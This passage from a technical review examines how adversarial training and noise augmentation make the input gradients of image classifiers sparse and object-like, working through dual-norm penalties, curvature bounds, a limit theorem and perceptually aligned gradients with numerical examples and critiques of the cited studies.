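In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos use this expansion to split adversarial training into a term that fits the labels and a term that flattens the loss around the training images. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the δ that most increases the loss to first order moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its derivative, which is the fast gradient sign step. To first order, training on such examples is the same as penalising the sum of the absolute values of the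 gradient's entries.

For a one-layer model, there is an exact formula. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, consider losses of the form g(−y w · x), where y is 1 or −1 and g never decreases. The worst loss under a limit on each pixel is

g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w · x),

so the adversary lowers the true class's score by ε‖w‖₁ whatever the image. In the linear model with weights (3, −4, 0), a budget of 0.1 per input lowers the logit by 0.7. The table gives the result for the two inputs used earlier, with A as the true class.

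| Input | Logit | Clean loss | Worst loss, first-order estimate | Worst loss, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 2) | 1 | 0.313 | 0.502 | 0.554 |
| (2, 0.25, 2) | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0114 | 0.0135 |

The estimates are too low because cross-entropy rises faster and faster as the logit falls.

The penalty at the second input is tiny because it applies to the loss gradient, which fades as the network becomes confident. Scaling up all the logits could therefore reduce the penalty, but only on images that are farther from the decision boundary than the budget reaches. On a closer image with a logit of 0.5, the adversary might lower the logit to −0.2, for a loss of 0.80. Doubling all the weights turns −0.2 into −0.4 and raises the loss to 0.91. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 45.8% accuracy under attack, and larger logits would have raised the worst loss on the other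 54.2% of test images. This is a reason to expect adversarial training to shrink the logit gradient as well as the loss gradient.

Helland and VanHoudnos trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, some with PGD and a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and one with an explicit penalty on the sum of absolute gradient entries, at 64 times the weight that the formula implies. The penalised network resisted attacks better than a standard one but worse than the PGD-trained one, so at this budget the first-order term captures only part of the effect of adversarial training, and the behaviour of the loss further from the image also matters. They trained each network only once, for 15 epochs.

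They also trained a network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds to the clean loss a weighted penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. When the weight was 10,000, so that this flattening term dominated the loss, the network labelled every image "ship". A classifier that gives the same output for every image has a gradient of zero, the smallest and smoothest possible.

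### Sparse gradients and the choice of norm

The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 5, so an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in either case. If the budget of 0.1 applies to each pixel instead, the loss rises by 0.7 for (3, 4) and 0.5 for (5, 0), because the entries add up to 7 and 5. The difference grows with the number of inputs. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values has entries that sum to √3072, or about 55, while one with a single nonzero entry has a sum of 1.

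Adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel keeps pushing small gradient entries toward zero, because it penalizes the sum of the entries' absolute values. Reducing an entry from 0.01 to zero lowers that sum by 0.01. If another entry is 5, the same reduction lowers the gradient's Euclidean length by only 0.00001, so training that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length does almost nothing to remove the small entry.

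Whether a network can afford a sparser gradient depends on the data. Suppose two pixels carry the same signal s, one of them more weakly, with x₁ = s and x₂ = 0.8s. To classify well, a linear model needs its output to rise by 5 per unit of s. Many pairs of weights achieve this:

| Weights | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (3.05, 2.44) | 5.49 | 3.90 |
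| (0, 6.25) | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The first row has the smallest possible sum, and the second has the smallest possible length. Training with a limit on each pixel therefore drops the weaker pixel, while training with a Euclidean limit keeps both pixels and weights them by strength. (If the two pixels were equally strong, every way of dividing the weight between them would have the same sum, and the pixel limit would have no preference.)

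The sparse gradient (5, 0) is faithful because the model ignores x₂. But someone who uses it to find which pixels carry information about the label will miss x₂, which predicts the label almost as well as x₁. In their tutorial, Nielsen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison that is consistent with this. Attributions from networks trained with Euclidean attacks were better at emphasising important features, and those from networks trained with a pixel limit were better at identifying unimportant ones.

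Helland and VanHoudnos conclude that limiting the largest pixel change has the strongest smoothing effect, because the sum of the gradient's absolute values is never smaller than its Euclidean length. But they compare the limits at equal ε, which does not make the attacks equally strong. At ε = 0.1, an attack can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 5.5 under the per-pixel limit, but only 0.1 under a Euclidean limit.

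### Worst-case and random directions

Random noise changes the loss much less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, d the input dimension, and r the length of the perturbation. A perturbation along g increases the loss the most, by about r‖g‖. A perturbation in a random direction changes the loss by about r‖g‖ times the cosine of its angle with g. The squared cosines between g and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average squared cosine for a random direction is 1/d, and the typical change is about r‖g‖/√d.

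The worst direction therefore has √d times the effect of a typical one. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Gaussian noise would need a σ of 0.5 to change the loss as much as a Euclidean adversary with a budget of 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, that noise has a length of about 28 and would hide most of the picture.

The penalty from small noise is proportional to σ², while the adversarial penalty is proportional to ε to first order, because the adversary only ever raises the loss. For the linear model at (1, 0.5, 2), noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 0.025 to the average loss, and a Euclidean adversary with ε = 0.1 adds about 0.16. Reducing both σ and ε to 0.01 makes the noise penalty about a hundred times smaller but the adversarial penalty only about twelve times smaller.

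When the limit applies to each pixel, the fair comparison is with random-sign noise, which moves every pixel up or down by ε. The typical change from this noise is ε‖g‖₂, and the worst-case change is ε‖g‖₁. The ratio of worst-case to typical change, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, is 55 for an evenly spread CIFAR-10 gradient and 1 for a gradient with a single nonzero entry. The Hoyer score uses the same ratio to measure sparsity, so the adversary has less of an advantage over random noise when a network's gradient is sparser.

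### Curvature

The first-order penalty concerns the size of the gradient. To say something about how fast it changes, Yeh and colleagues go one order further. For two classes, a single logit f with second derivatives everywhere, and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), they prove that

E[worst loss] ≤ E[L(x)] + ε E‖∇f(x)‖_* + (ε²/2) E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖∇²f(x + δ)‖ ].

The proof bounds how much the logit can change between x and x + δ. The slope at x contributes at most ε‖∇f‖_*, and the change in slope along the way contributes at most the Hessian term. The logistic loss never changes faster than the logit, so the logit's worst-case change also bounds the rise in the loss.

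Yeh and colleagues infer that adversarial training in effect penalises both the gradient and the Hessian, and so produces gradients that are small and smooth. The bound does not establish this. It guarantees that a network with a small gradient and a small Hessian has a low adversarial loss, but a network can also have a low adversarial loss with a large Hessian. Take the logit

f(t) = t + 0.001 sin(1000t).

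The logit's slope swings between 0 and 2, and its second derivative reaches 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the Hessian term in the bound is 5. Yet removing the ripple would change the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, because the ripple never moves the logit by more than that. Removing it would therefore barely improve the adversarial training objective, even though the ripple makes the gradient useless for predicting the effect of any step large enough to matter.

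Larger ripples do affect the adversarial loss, and whether slope or curvature matters more depends on the perturbation budget ε. If the gradient has size G and the Hessian has size at most H, the two terms in the bound are εG and ε²H/2, which are equal when ε = 2G/H. For f(t) = t + 0.1 sin(20t), G is 3 at t = 0 and H is 40, so the terms are equal at ε = 0.15. With a budget of 0.01 they are 0.03 and 0.002, so training penalizes almost only the slope. With a budget of 0.3 they are 0.9 and 1.8, so the curvature term is larger.

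Curvature also matters at images where the slope is zero. If the true class's logit is 5 − 20t², an image at t = 0 has zero gradient, but an adversary with a budget of 0.3 can still lower the logit by 1.8. Adversarial training would flatten this peak. It would not flatten the valley 5 + 20t², which has the same amount of curvature, because moving away from t = 0 there only raises the logit.

Training with a weak attack can even produce curvature in the loss. Networks trained on single large fast-gradient-sign steps can resist those steps while having no resistance to PGD. If the loss were linear across the perturbation budget, the single step would find the worst case, and a network that resisted it would also resist PGD. The loss in these networks must therefore curve sharply within the budget.

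Finally, a falling bound can come from shrinkage alone, which does not extend the distance over which the gradient is reliable.

Yeh and colleagues trained MNIST networks with and without PGD and measured the max-sensitivity of the gradient multiplied by the image. It was 2.32 for the standard network and 0.21 for the robust one. They describe scaling each map to unit norm first, which would remove the effect of shrinkage. But two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so they appear not to have scaled the maps here. Some of the elevenfold drop may therefore come from smaller gradients. Smaller gradients are also not necessarily smoother in every sense, since Bhusal and colleagues found that the map can change more relative to the logits after adversarial training.

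### Weak features in one-layer models

Chalasani and colleagues gave an early explanation of why adversarial training makes attributions sparse. They define the strength of a feature as a = E[y xᵢ], its average product with the label, after shifting the feature so that its means in the two classes are opposite. They then follow the weights through one step of training with a limit on each pixel. For a feature that is independent of the others given the label, and whose weight has the same sign as its strength, the average growth of the weight is at most

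c(|a| − ε),

where c is the average slope of the loss and is never negative. Suppose ε is 0.1. A feature with strength 0.05 has a limit of −0.05c, so its weight shrinks on average whenever it isn't zero. For a feature with strength 0.5, the limit is 0.4c, and its weight can grow. In standard training ε is zero, so even the weak feature can gain weight. An image with thousands of weakly predictive pixels can then end up with small gradient entries everywhere.

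The result describes a single training step, not the network at the end of training. It also assumes that features (or groups of features) are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

In experiments that went beyond one-layer models, Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, a standard way to get sparse models. They measured how much each method raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps, at roughly similar accuracy.

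| Dataset | Type of model | Gain from adversarial training | Gain from weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.022 |

The dual-norm derivation explains this pattern fairly well. In logistic regression the weights are the logit gradient, so the two methods penalise the same numbers. In a deep network the gradient depends on the product of many layers' weights, so a network with sparse weights can still have a dense gradient. Adversarial training penalises the gradient itself, whatever the architecture. The table is less direct evidence about plain gradients, because Integrated Gradients multiplies averaged gradients by the input's difference from a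 reference image. On MNIST, with a black reference image, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution under any training method.

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to training for stable explanations. Their stability term is the largest sum of absolute Integrated Gradients attributions of the loss when the reference is a perturbed copy of the image. In a one-layer model this equals the largest rise in the loss, so the equivalence follows almost directly from the definition. The result reveals little about the plain gradient, because a linear model's logit gradient is the same at every input, however the model is trained.

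### The total-variation objective

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the explanation from linear models to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs,

f(x) = b₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

There are two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a higher output favours class 1. Instead of replacing each image with its worst perturbation, they keep the clean loss and add a penalty:

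- for an image with label 0, the most that f can rise within the budget, max f(x + δ) − f(x);
- for an image with label 1, the most that f can fall, f(x) − min f(x + δ).

The average of these amounts over the training set, divided by ε, is what they call the nonlocal total variation. As ε shrinks, each amount divided by ε approaches ‖∇f(x)‖_*, so the total variation approaches the average dual norm of the gradient. The full objective is

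clean loss + ε × total variation + λ × weight decay,

where weight decay is half the sum of the squares of all the aᵢ and of all the entries of the wᵢ.

This objective matches ordinary adversarial training, apart from the weight decay, when the loss is the absolute error |f(x) − y| and outputs are between 0 and 1. For label 0, the worst loss is max f(x + δ), which is the clean loss f(x) plus the most that f can rise. For label 1, it is the clean loss 1 − f(x) plus the most that f can fall. Lunk and colleagues state the equivalence for the absolute error when they introduce the objective, but say in their discussion of limitations that it holds only for the zero-one loss, which counts errors.

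Either way, it does not hold for cross-entropy, and the gap can be large even in the linear model. At (2, 0.25, 2) the logit is 5, the clean loss is 0.0067, and an adversary with a budget of 0.1 per input lowers the logit by 0.7. Ordinary adversarial training adds 0.0068 to the loss, whereas the total-variation objective adds the whole 0.7, about a hundred times as much, because it penalises the logit gradient regardless of confidence. Lunk and colleagues expect an analysis of ordinary adversarial training to lead to a penalty on the loss gradient instead, as in the first-order derivation.

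### The limit theorem

Their theorem describes what happens to the solutions of this objective as the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units m grow while ε and λ shrink. It says that some subsequence of the solutions converges to a function that has the lowest possible average loss on the whole population. Among all such functions, it is one that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖_* + α [f]_B.

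The Barron semi-norm [f]_B is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network of this type, including infinitely wide ones, that computes f. The constant α is the limit of λ/ε. If the adversarial perturbation is bounded at each pixel, the first term is the average sum of absolute gradient entries, and for a linear model the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. With α = 1, this equals 12 for the weights (3, 4) and 10 for (5, 0). If the perturbation's Euclidean norm is bounded instead, the expression equals 10 for both.

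For nonlinear networks, the penalty can make gradients sparse in two ways, and Lunk and colleagues expect both. It can make the gradient zero at most images and leave it nonzero near the decision boundary, and it can concentrate the gradient on a few pixels in the images where it is nonzero.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The loss cannot change faster than a constant times the output, and classifiers that give every input the same large positive or negative output must do clearly worse than the best one.
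- Each class has a continuous density, and the total density is above zero everywhere in the input domain.
- Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest population loss.
- λ and ε shrink at the same rate, and slowly enough compared with n and m. For example, m = n and λ = ε = n^(−1/3) would do.

The density assumption is unrealistic for photographs, since almost all arrangements of pixel values look like static and never occur as photographs. A large training set can also be far from the limit. One quantity that must go to zero, (log n)^(3/2) / (ε√n), is still about 5 with a million training examples and ε = n^(−1/3).

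A more basic difficulty is that the theorem does not explain sparsity under cross-entropy, although Lunk and colleagues correctly list cross-entropy among the losses it covers. The penalty can select a function with a sparse gradient only if several functions tie for the lowest population loss. Absolute error allows such ties because any output from 0 to 1 is equally good wherever the two labels are equally likely. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the output, so under these assumptions only one function can have the lowest loss, and the penalty cannot change which function is selected. The explanation for sparsity under cross-entropy has to come from budgets above zero, where the penalty trades off against the fit to the labels.

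The proof also covers only two classes and one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes and to deep residual networks, for which similar mathematical tools exist.

### Tests on small networks

They first tested the theory on points in a square. In an inner square both labels were equally likely, so the data did not determine where the decision boundary should run there. Outside it, one label had a probability of 90%. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points. Ordinary training produced a boundary that wound through the inner square to fit individual points. With a limit on the change to each coordinate, both adversarial training and the total-variation objective produced a boundary made largely of horizontal and vertical pieces. The gradient is at right angles to the boundary, so along these pieces it has only one nonzero entry. With a Euclidean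 limit, the boundary was short and simple but ran roughly diagonally, so the gradient had two nonzero entries. These results agree with the theory.

The second test used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and ships and networks with 4,096 hidden units. The Hoyer scores of the gradients were:

| Training | Hoyer score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Ordinary, with weight decay | about 0.12 |
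| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| Total-variation objective | 0.22 |

Both robust methods raised the Hoyer score, but weight decay alone did not. The adversarially trained network's gradient, at 0.20, is still not very sparse. It is about as concentrated as a list of independent Gaussian random numbers of the same length, which scores about 0.21. The ordinary network's gradient, at 0.12, is spread more evenly than that noise. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which measures the adversary's advantage over random signs, falls from about 49 for the ordinary network to about 45 for the adversarially trained one, out of a possible 55.

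### Tests on deep networks

Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several budgets, using five random seeds and the same weight decay throughout. For ImageNet they used ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained with different budgets. On both datasets, a larger budget gave a smaller average sum of absolute gradient entries, and more entries fell below fixed thresholds. Even a small budget, which kept clean accuracy close to that of a standard network, reduced the sum significantly. The results hardly varied between seeds.

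Neither of those measures separates sparsity from shrinkage, because dividing every entry by ten also lowers the sum and pushes more entries below a threshold. The Hoyer score does not depend on scale, and it also rose with the budget on both datasets, which is better evidence that the gradients became more concentrated. In a robust ImageNet network trained with a budget of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, many more entries were close to zero than in the standard network, but very few were exactly zero, so the gradients were not sparse in the strict sense.

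In the most informative experiment, Lunk and colleagues changed the norm, training ResNet-18 networks against Euclidean attacks with a range of budgets. Accuracy under attack and the sum of absolute gradient entries both changed, so the training did affect the networks. But the Hoyer score fell somewhat as the budget grew. In separate runs without attacks, changing the strength of weight decay had little effect on the score.

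This result matches the prediction from the dual norm and would be hard to explain if robustness in general made gradients sparse. The slight fall would also make sense if a Euclidean limit leads a network to spread its reliance over redundant pixels, as in the example with two copies of a signal, though the experiment did not test for that. Findings about the sparsity of "adversarially trained" networks therefore depend on which norm the researchers used.

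In the experiments, the gradients became sparser as the budget grew, while the theorem concerns budgets that shrink to zero. The two results don't conflict, because the theorem has the amount of data and the width of the network grow as the budget shrinks, and the experiments keep both fixed. Because of this difference, the experimental trend supports the first-order penalty more directly than it supports the limit theorem.

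The theory also makes no definite prediction about the gradients of the wrong classes, because in its multiclass version the penalty on each image applies only to the logit of the true class. Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits for a photograph of a hummingbird. In the robust networks these gradients were sparser and more structured than in the standard one, much like the gradient for the true class. They suggest that the theory could account for this if the classes overlap enough in pixel space, since the penalty for goldfish images would then also act near the hummingbird. A simpler possible explanation for ordinary adversarial training is that the loss gradient combines the gradients of all the logits, so a penalty on it can also affect those of the wrong classes.

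## Why gradients of robust models resemble the object in the image

After noise augmentation or adversarial training, the saliency map for a photograph of a dog often looks like a dog. Both methods penalize the size of the gradient, but this doesn't explain the resemblance, because a small, sparse gradient can still look like static.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described this effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using networks trained with PGD under both a per-pixel and a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. They drew the gradient of the loss as an image for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet grouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. The gradients of standard networks had no pattern a person could make out, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features of the object. The researchers judged the pictures by eye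 and called their experiments "only exploratory".

They also followed the loss gradient much farther than in training, using a Euclidean budget of 40 instead of 1 on the ImageNet subset. The resulting image looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph when the network was standard, but often looked like a member of another class when the network was robust.

They suggest that people ignore such small perturbations, so training a network to ignore them too brings it closer to human vision. This explains what disappears from the gradient better than it explains what remains, because a network could resist every small perturbation and still recognise dogs by the grass they stand on.

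### Alignment between an image and its gradient

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced visual judgement with a number. They define the alignment of an image x with the gradient of its logit z as

α(x) = |x · ∇z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

The alignment between an image and its gradient is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between them. For a two-class linear model without a constant term, this equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. The model's score is w · x, and moving along w changes it fastest, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the distance to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖. For the input (2, 0.25, 2) and weights (3, −4, 0), the score and ‖w‖ are both 5, so the alignment and the distance are both 1. If the images keep the same length, a linear classifier of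 this kind can only move its boundary farther from them if its weights look more like them.

A ReLU network without bias terms behaves similarly. Doubling its input doubles every logit, so each logit equals x · ∇z(x). If one computes the alignment for the difference between the predicted class's logit and its nearest rival's, it equals the distance to the boundary as estimated by linear extrapolation. Real networks have biases, which contribute a constant β to this difference within each linear region. The equality then becomes a bound,

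estimated distance ≤ α + |β| / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the logit difference. A distant boundary therefore implies strong alignment only when the bias term is small.

Alignment also depends on how we encode the image. Using only its first two inputs, the linear model has score 3x₁ − 4x₂. For the image (1, 0), the distance to the decision boundary and the alignment are both 0.6. If we invert the colours by replacing each x with u = 1 − x, the image becomes (0, 1) and the same classifier's score becomes −1 − 3u₁ + 4u₂. The boundary is still 0.6 away, but the alignment rises to 0.8. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability for this kind of reason.

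They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned several copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying the strength of a penalty on the loss gradient. They estimated distances to the decision boundary by attacking 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the bias terms began to dominate.

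Within a single network, images farther from the boundary had clearly higher alignment on MNIST, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. The ImageNet gradients pointed against the image about as often as along it, and the rise in the median came from a wider spread in both directions. The linear argument therefore describes an average difference between more and less robust networks, and a single well-aligned map doesn't show that the network is robust at that image.

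### The same effect without adversarial training

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the effect in smoothed classifiers, which average a network's outputs over noisy copies of each image. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with noise of σ = 0.5. They altered a photograph in 300 steps to raise the average logit of a chosen class, staying within a Euclidean distance of 40 from the original. Each step followed the average gradient over 20 noisy copies. The images came to resemble the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, whereas a standard network produced grain. With σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, and with σ = 0.25 it produced parts of the object scattered across the image.

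This is good evidence that the resemblance does not depend on PGD training, but weaker evidence about single gradient maps, because each image is built from hundreds of gradients whose random errors can cancel. The averaging over noisy copies also makes it hard to attribute the resemblance to the training alone, although Kaur and colleagues found that images made with one noisy copy per step were only slightly less developed than those made with 20.

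In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022), Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested whether training a network to have gradients that resemble the object makes it robust. They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an extra loss term that was lowest when each class's logit gradient pointed from the image towards a representative of that class. Even when the representative was one arbitrary training image, accuracy against attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 rose from 0% to 47%, compared with 61% for adversarial training. Because the target directions differed between classes, a network could not match them just by adding the same function to every logit, and had to change how it separated the classes.

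### Directions on and off the data manifold

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. They are often idealised as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small change to an image can then be split into a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part at right angles to it, which leads away from plausible images. Srinivas and colleagues use this split to explain why robust models have gradients that resemble the object.

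If the two correlated pixels from the previous section are x₁ = s and x₂ = 0.8s in every image, the manifold is a line in the direction (1, 0.8). A linear model with weights (5, 0) gives the required output everywhere on this line. Its gradient splits into (3.05, 2.44) along the line and (1.95, −2.44) perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of these parts are 15.2 and 9.8, so 39% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold.

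Srinivas and colleagues define two ratios, using g_off for the off-manifold part of the gradient, u for random noise and u_off for its off-manifold part:

- **Gradient alignment:** ‖g_off‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖².
- **Relative off-manifold robustness:** E(f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / E(f(x + u) − f(x))².

They prove that the ratios are equal when u is Gaussian and σ shrinks to zero. For small noise, the change in output is about ∇f · u, and its average square is σ²‖∇f‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average square is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves the gradient ratio, which is 0.39 in the example. A proof for larger noise would require assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves.

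With this theorem, an experimenter can check a statement about the gradient's direction by perturbing images. The theorem does not imply that any particular network has a low ratio.

### Bayes-optimal classifiers and the signal manifold

A Bayes-optimal classifier is the best one that someone could build with complete knowledge of how images arise in each class. If the classes are equally common, its probabilities are p(i|x) = p(x|i) / Σ_j p(x|j), and so

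∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

Each ∇log p(x|j), called a score, points in the direction that most quickly makes x more typical of class j. These densities are undefined away from the data manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues use the densities of slightly noisy data, which are defined everywhere. They assume that the scores lie along the manifold. If so, the classifier's gradient does too, because it is a combination of scores.

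They then separate the pixels into a signal and a distractor, much as Bhalla and colleagues do. The distractor is the largest set of pixels that is statistically independent of the label. They argue that the scores of all classes agree on these pixels, so the distractor part cancels. Suppose the second of two pixels is the distractor, the scores are (2, 7) for class A and (−1, 7) for class B, and the probability of A is 0.7. The gradient of log p(A|x) is

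(2, 7) − 0.7 × (2, 7) − 0.3 × (−1, 7) = (0.9, 0).

According to their theorem, Bayes-optimal gradients lie on the "signal manifold", which means they highlight only pixels that help tell the classes apart.

The cancellation needs a stronger condition than their definition of a distractor provides. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of an object, x₂ is the brightness of the wall behind it, and both vary with the lighting. The wall on its own carries no information about the label, so it counts as a distractor. But the best classifier may subtract x₂ from x₁ to remove the effect of the lighting, and its gradient is then as large on the wall as on the object. The theorem is guaranteed to hold only if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known.

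Some datasets have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when a dataset has many varied classes, the background is also correlated with the label. The whole image is then signal, so the theorem doesn't restrict where the gradient can be large.

### Why robust training might have this effect

Trained networks are not Bayes-optimal, so Srinivas and colleagues add the hypothesis that robust training makes them less sensitive to changes off the signal manifold than to changes along it, even though the penalties treat all directions alike. Their main argument is that flattening the function along the manifold makes the labels harder to fit, whereas flattening it at right angles to the manifold does not. In the two-pixel example, changing the weights from (5, 0) to (3.05, 2.44) reduces the squared gradient norm from 25 to 15.2 and leaves every output on the data unchanged. The argument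 is exact for linear models, because a penalty on the squared weights makes the weights a combination of the training images, so they have no off-manifold part.

The argument works less well for other norms. As the previous section showed, adversarial training with a limit on each pixel favours (5, 0), the gradient that is 39% off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues used Euclidean attacks, but Tsipras and colleagues saw object-like gradients with a per-pixel limit as well, which this argument does not explain.

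Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis also concerns the data manifold rather than the signal manifold. A gradient that highlights a plausible change to the background lies on the data manifold too. They support the hypothesis with experiments but don't prove it rigorously.

### Experiments and the three regimes

With noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, sensitivity to off-manifold perturbations fell well before sensitivity to on-manifold ones. The same pattern appeared with a gradient penalty and with adversarial training.

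These measurements use perturbations of a fixed length, which is a much easier test than the ratio in the theorem. The estimated manifold has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 at right angles to it. A random off-manifold perturbation is spread over 23 times as many directions as an on-manifold one, so less of it falls along the gradient. If a network is equally sensitive to small perturbations of both kinds, 96% of its gradient's squared length is still off the manifold. That share falls to half only when on-manifold perturbations change the output about 4.8 times as much as off-manifold ones of the same length.

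Srinivas and colleagues measured how much the gradients look like images by comparing them with the score from a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by removing noise step by step. The score is (D(x, σ) − x) / σ², where D(x, σ) is the model's estimate of the clean image behind x. If a pixel is 0.7 in x and 0.5 in the estimate, and σ = 0.5, the score for that pixel is −0.8. They rated the similarity of the gradient and the score with LPIPS, which runs both through an image classifier and compares the internal activations. Earlier work had found that LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well.

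The similarity rose as robust training became stronger, reached a peak, and then fell. The rise also appeared in adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and on a 64 by 64 version of ImageNet they trained networks strongly enough to see the fall. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | About the same as in a standard network | High | Noisy |
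| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | About the same as in a standard network | High | Most like the score |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Reduced | Drops sharply | Less like the score |

The comparison can't fully justify the second regime's name. The score has large entries wherever a change would make the image more or less plausible, including in the background, whereas by the theorem a Bayes-optimal gradient leaves out the distractor. A gradient could therefore become more similar to the score by highlighting the distractor.

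Another problem with the main CIFAR-10 comparison is that it sums the logit gradients of all ten classes and compares the sum with a diffusion model that ignores class. Predictions depend only on the differences between logits, so they don't constrain the sum. Srinivas and colleagues got similar curves when they used the predicted class's gradient and a class-specific diffusion model. But if even the sum looks like an image, part of what people see in a logit gradient may be unrelated to the prediction.

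### The density model inside a classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret had already proposed an explanation for this. Suppose we treat the logits as defining a joint density of images and labels,

p(x, i) = exp(z_i(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant. Bayes' rule then gives back exactly the softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier can also be read as a density model. The logit gradient ∇z_i is that model's score for class i. Adding the same function to all the logits changes the density but not the predictions, so the task of classification does not determine the density. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that logit gradients look structured when this implicit density happens to be close to the real distribution of images.

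They tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. One was trained with an extra loss term, score matching, which brings the logit gradients closer to the score of the data. Another was trained with a term that has the opposite effect, and a third with a penalty on the logit gradient's norm. They generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient that increases one class's logit, then checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised that class.

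| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The gradient maps also looked more like objects with score matching and with the gradient penalty. The penalty contains no term for the density of images, and Srinivas and Fleuret left open why it improves the implicit density so much. A theorem in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) partly explains the effect of noise augmentation. It shows that a gradient-alignment objective is part of how the noisy cross-entropy loss changes with the noise level, and the paper presents this as evidence that robust learning has generative properties.

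In another test, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in a map with the image's mean value and measured the standard network's accuracy. The standard network kept more of its accuracy when the ranking came from the gradient-penalised or score-matched network than from its own gradient. The most likely reason is that the maps from those other networks pick out pixels that are informative in the data, and most networks that are accurate use those pixels.

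### From resemblance to faithfulness

If a robust network labels a photograph "camel" and its gradient outlines the camel but not the sand, the network did not necessarily recognise the camel by its body.

If the map shows a logit gradient, the outline may come from a part of the logit that has no effect on the decision. Let c be the contrast of the animal's outline and s the colour of the ground, and let the logits be

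z_camel = 3s + 10c and z_cow = −3s + 10c.

The gradient of z_camel is 10 for the outline and 3 for the ground, so the map shows a camel. But the difference between the logits is 6s, so the classifier decides by the ground alone. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar effect by altering a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. The alteration badly distorted the heatmaps based on the logits and made them look much the same for every class, but it did not change the softmax outputs or the heatmaps based on them. Because the network was deliberately altered, this doesn't show that ordinary or robust training produces a term that affects the logits but not their differences.

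The pictures that Tsipras and colleagues published show loss gradients. Loss gradients don't contain the shared term, so that term cannot explain why they look like objects.

Even with the loss gradient, resemblance is poor evidence of faithfulness, because a map that follows the camel's edges will look right whatever the network uses. LPIPS has the same weakness, because it compares two pictures without testing how the network responds. People may also reject a correct map. In the lighting example, a faithful gradient highlights the wall, which most people would think is a mistake.

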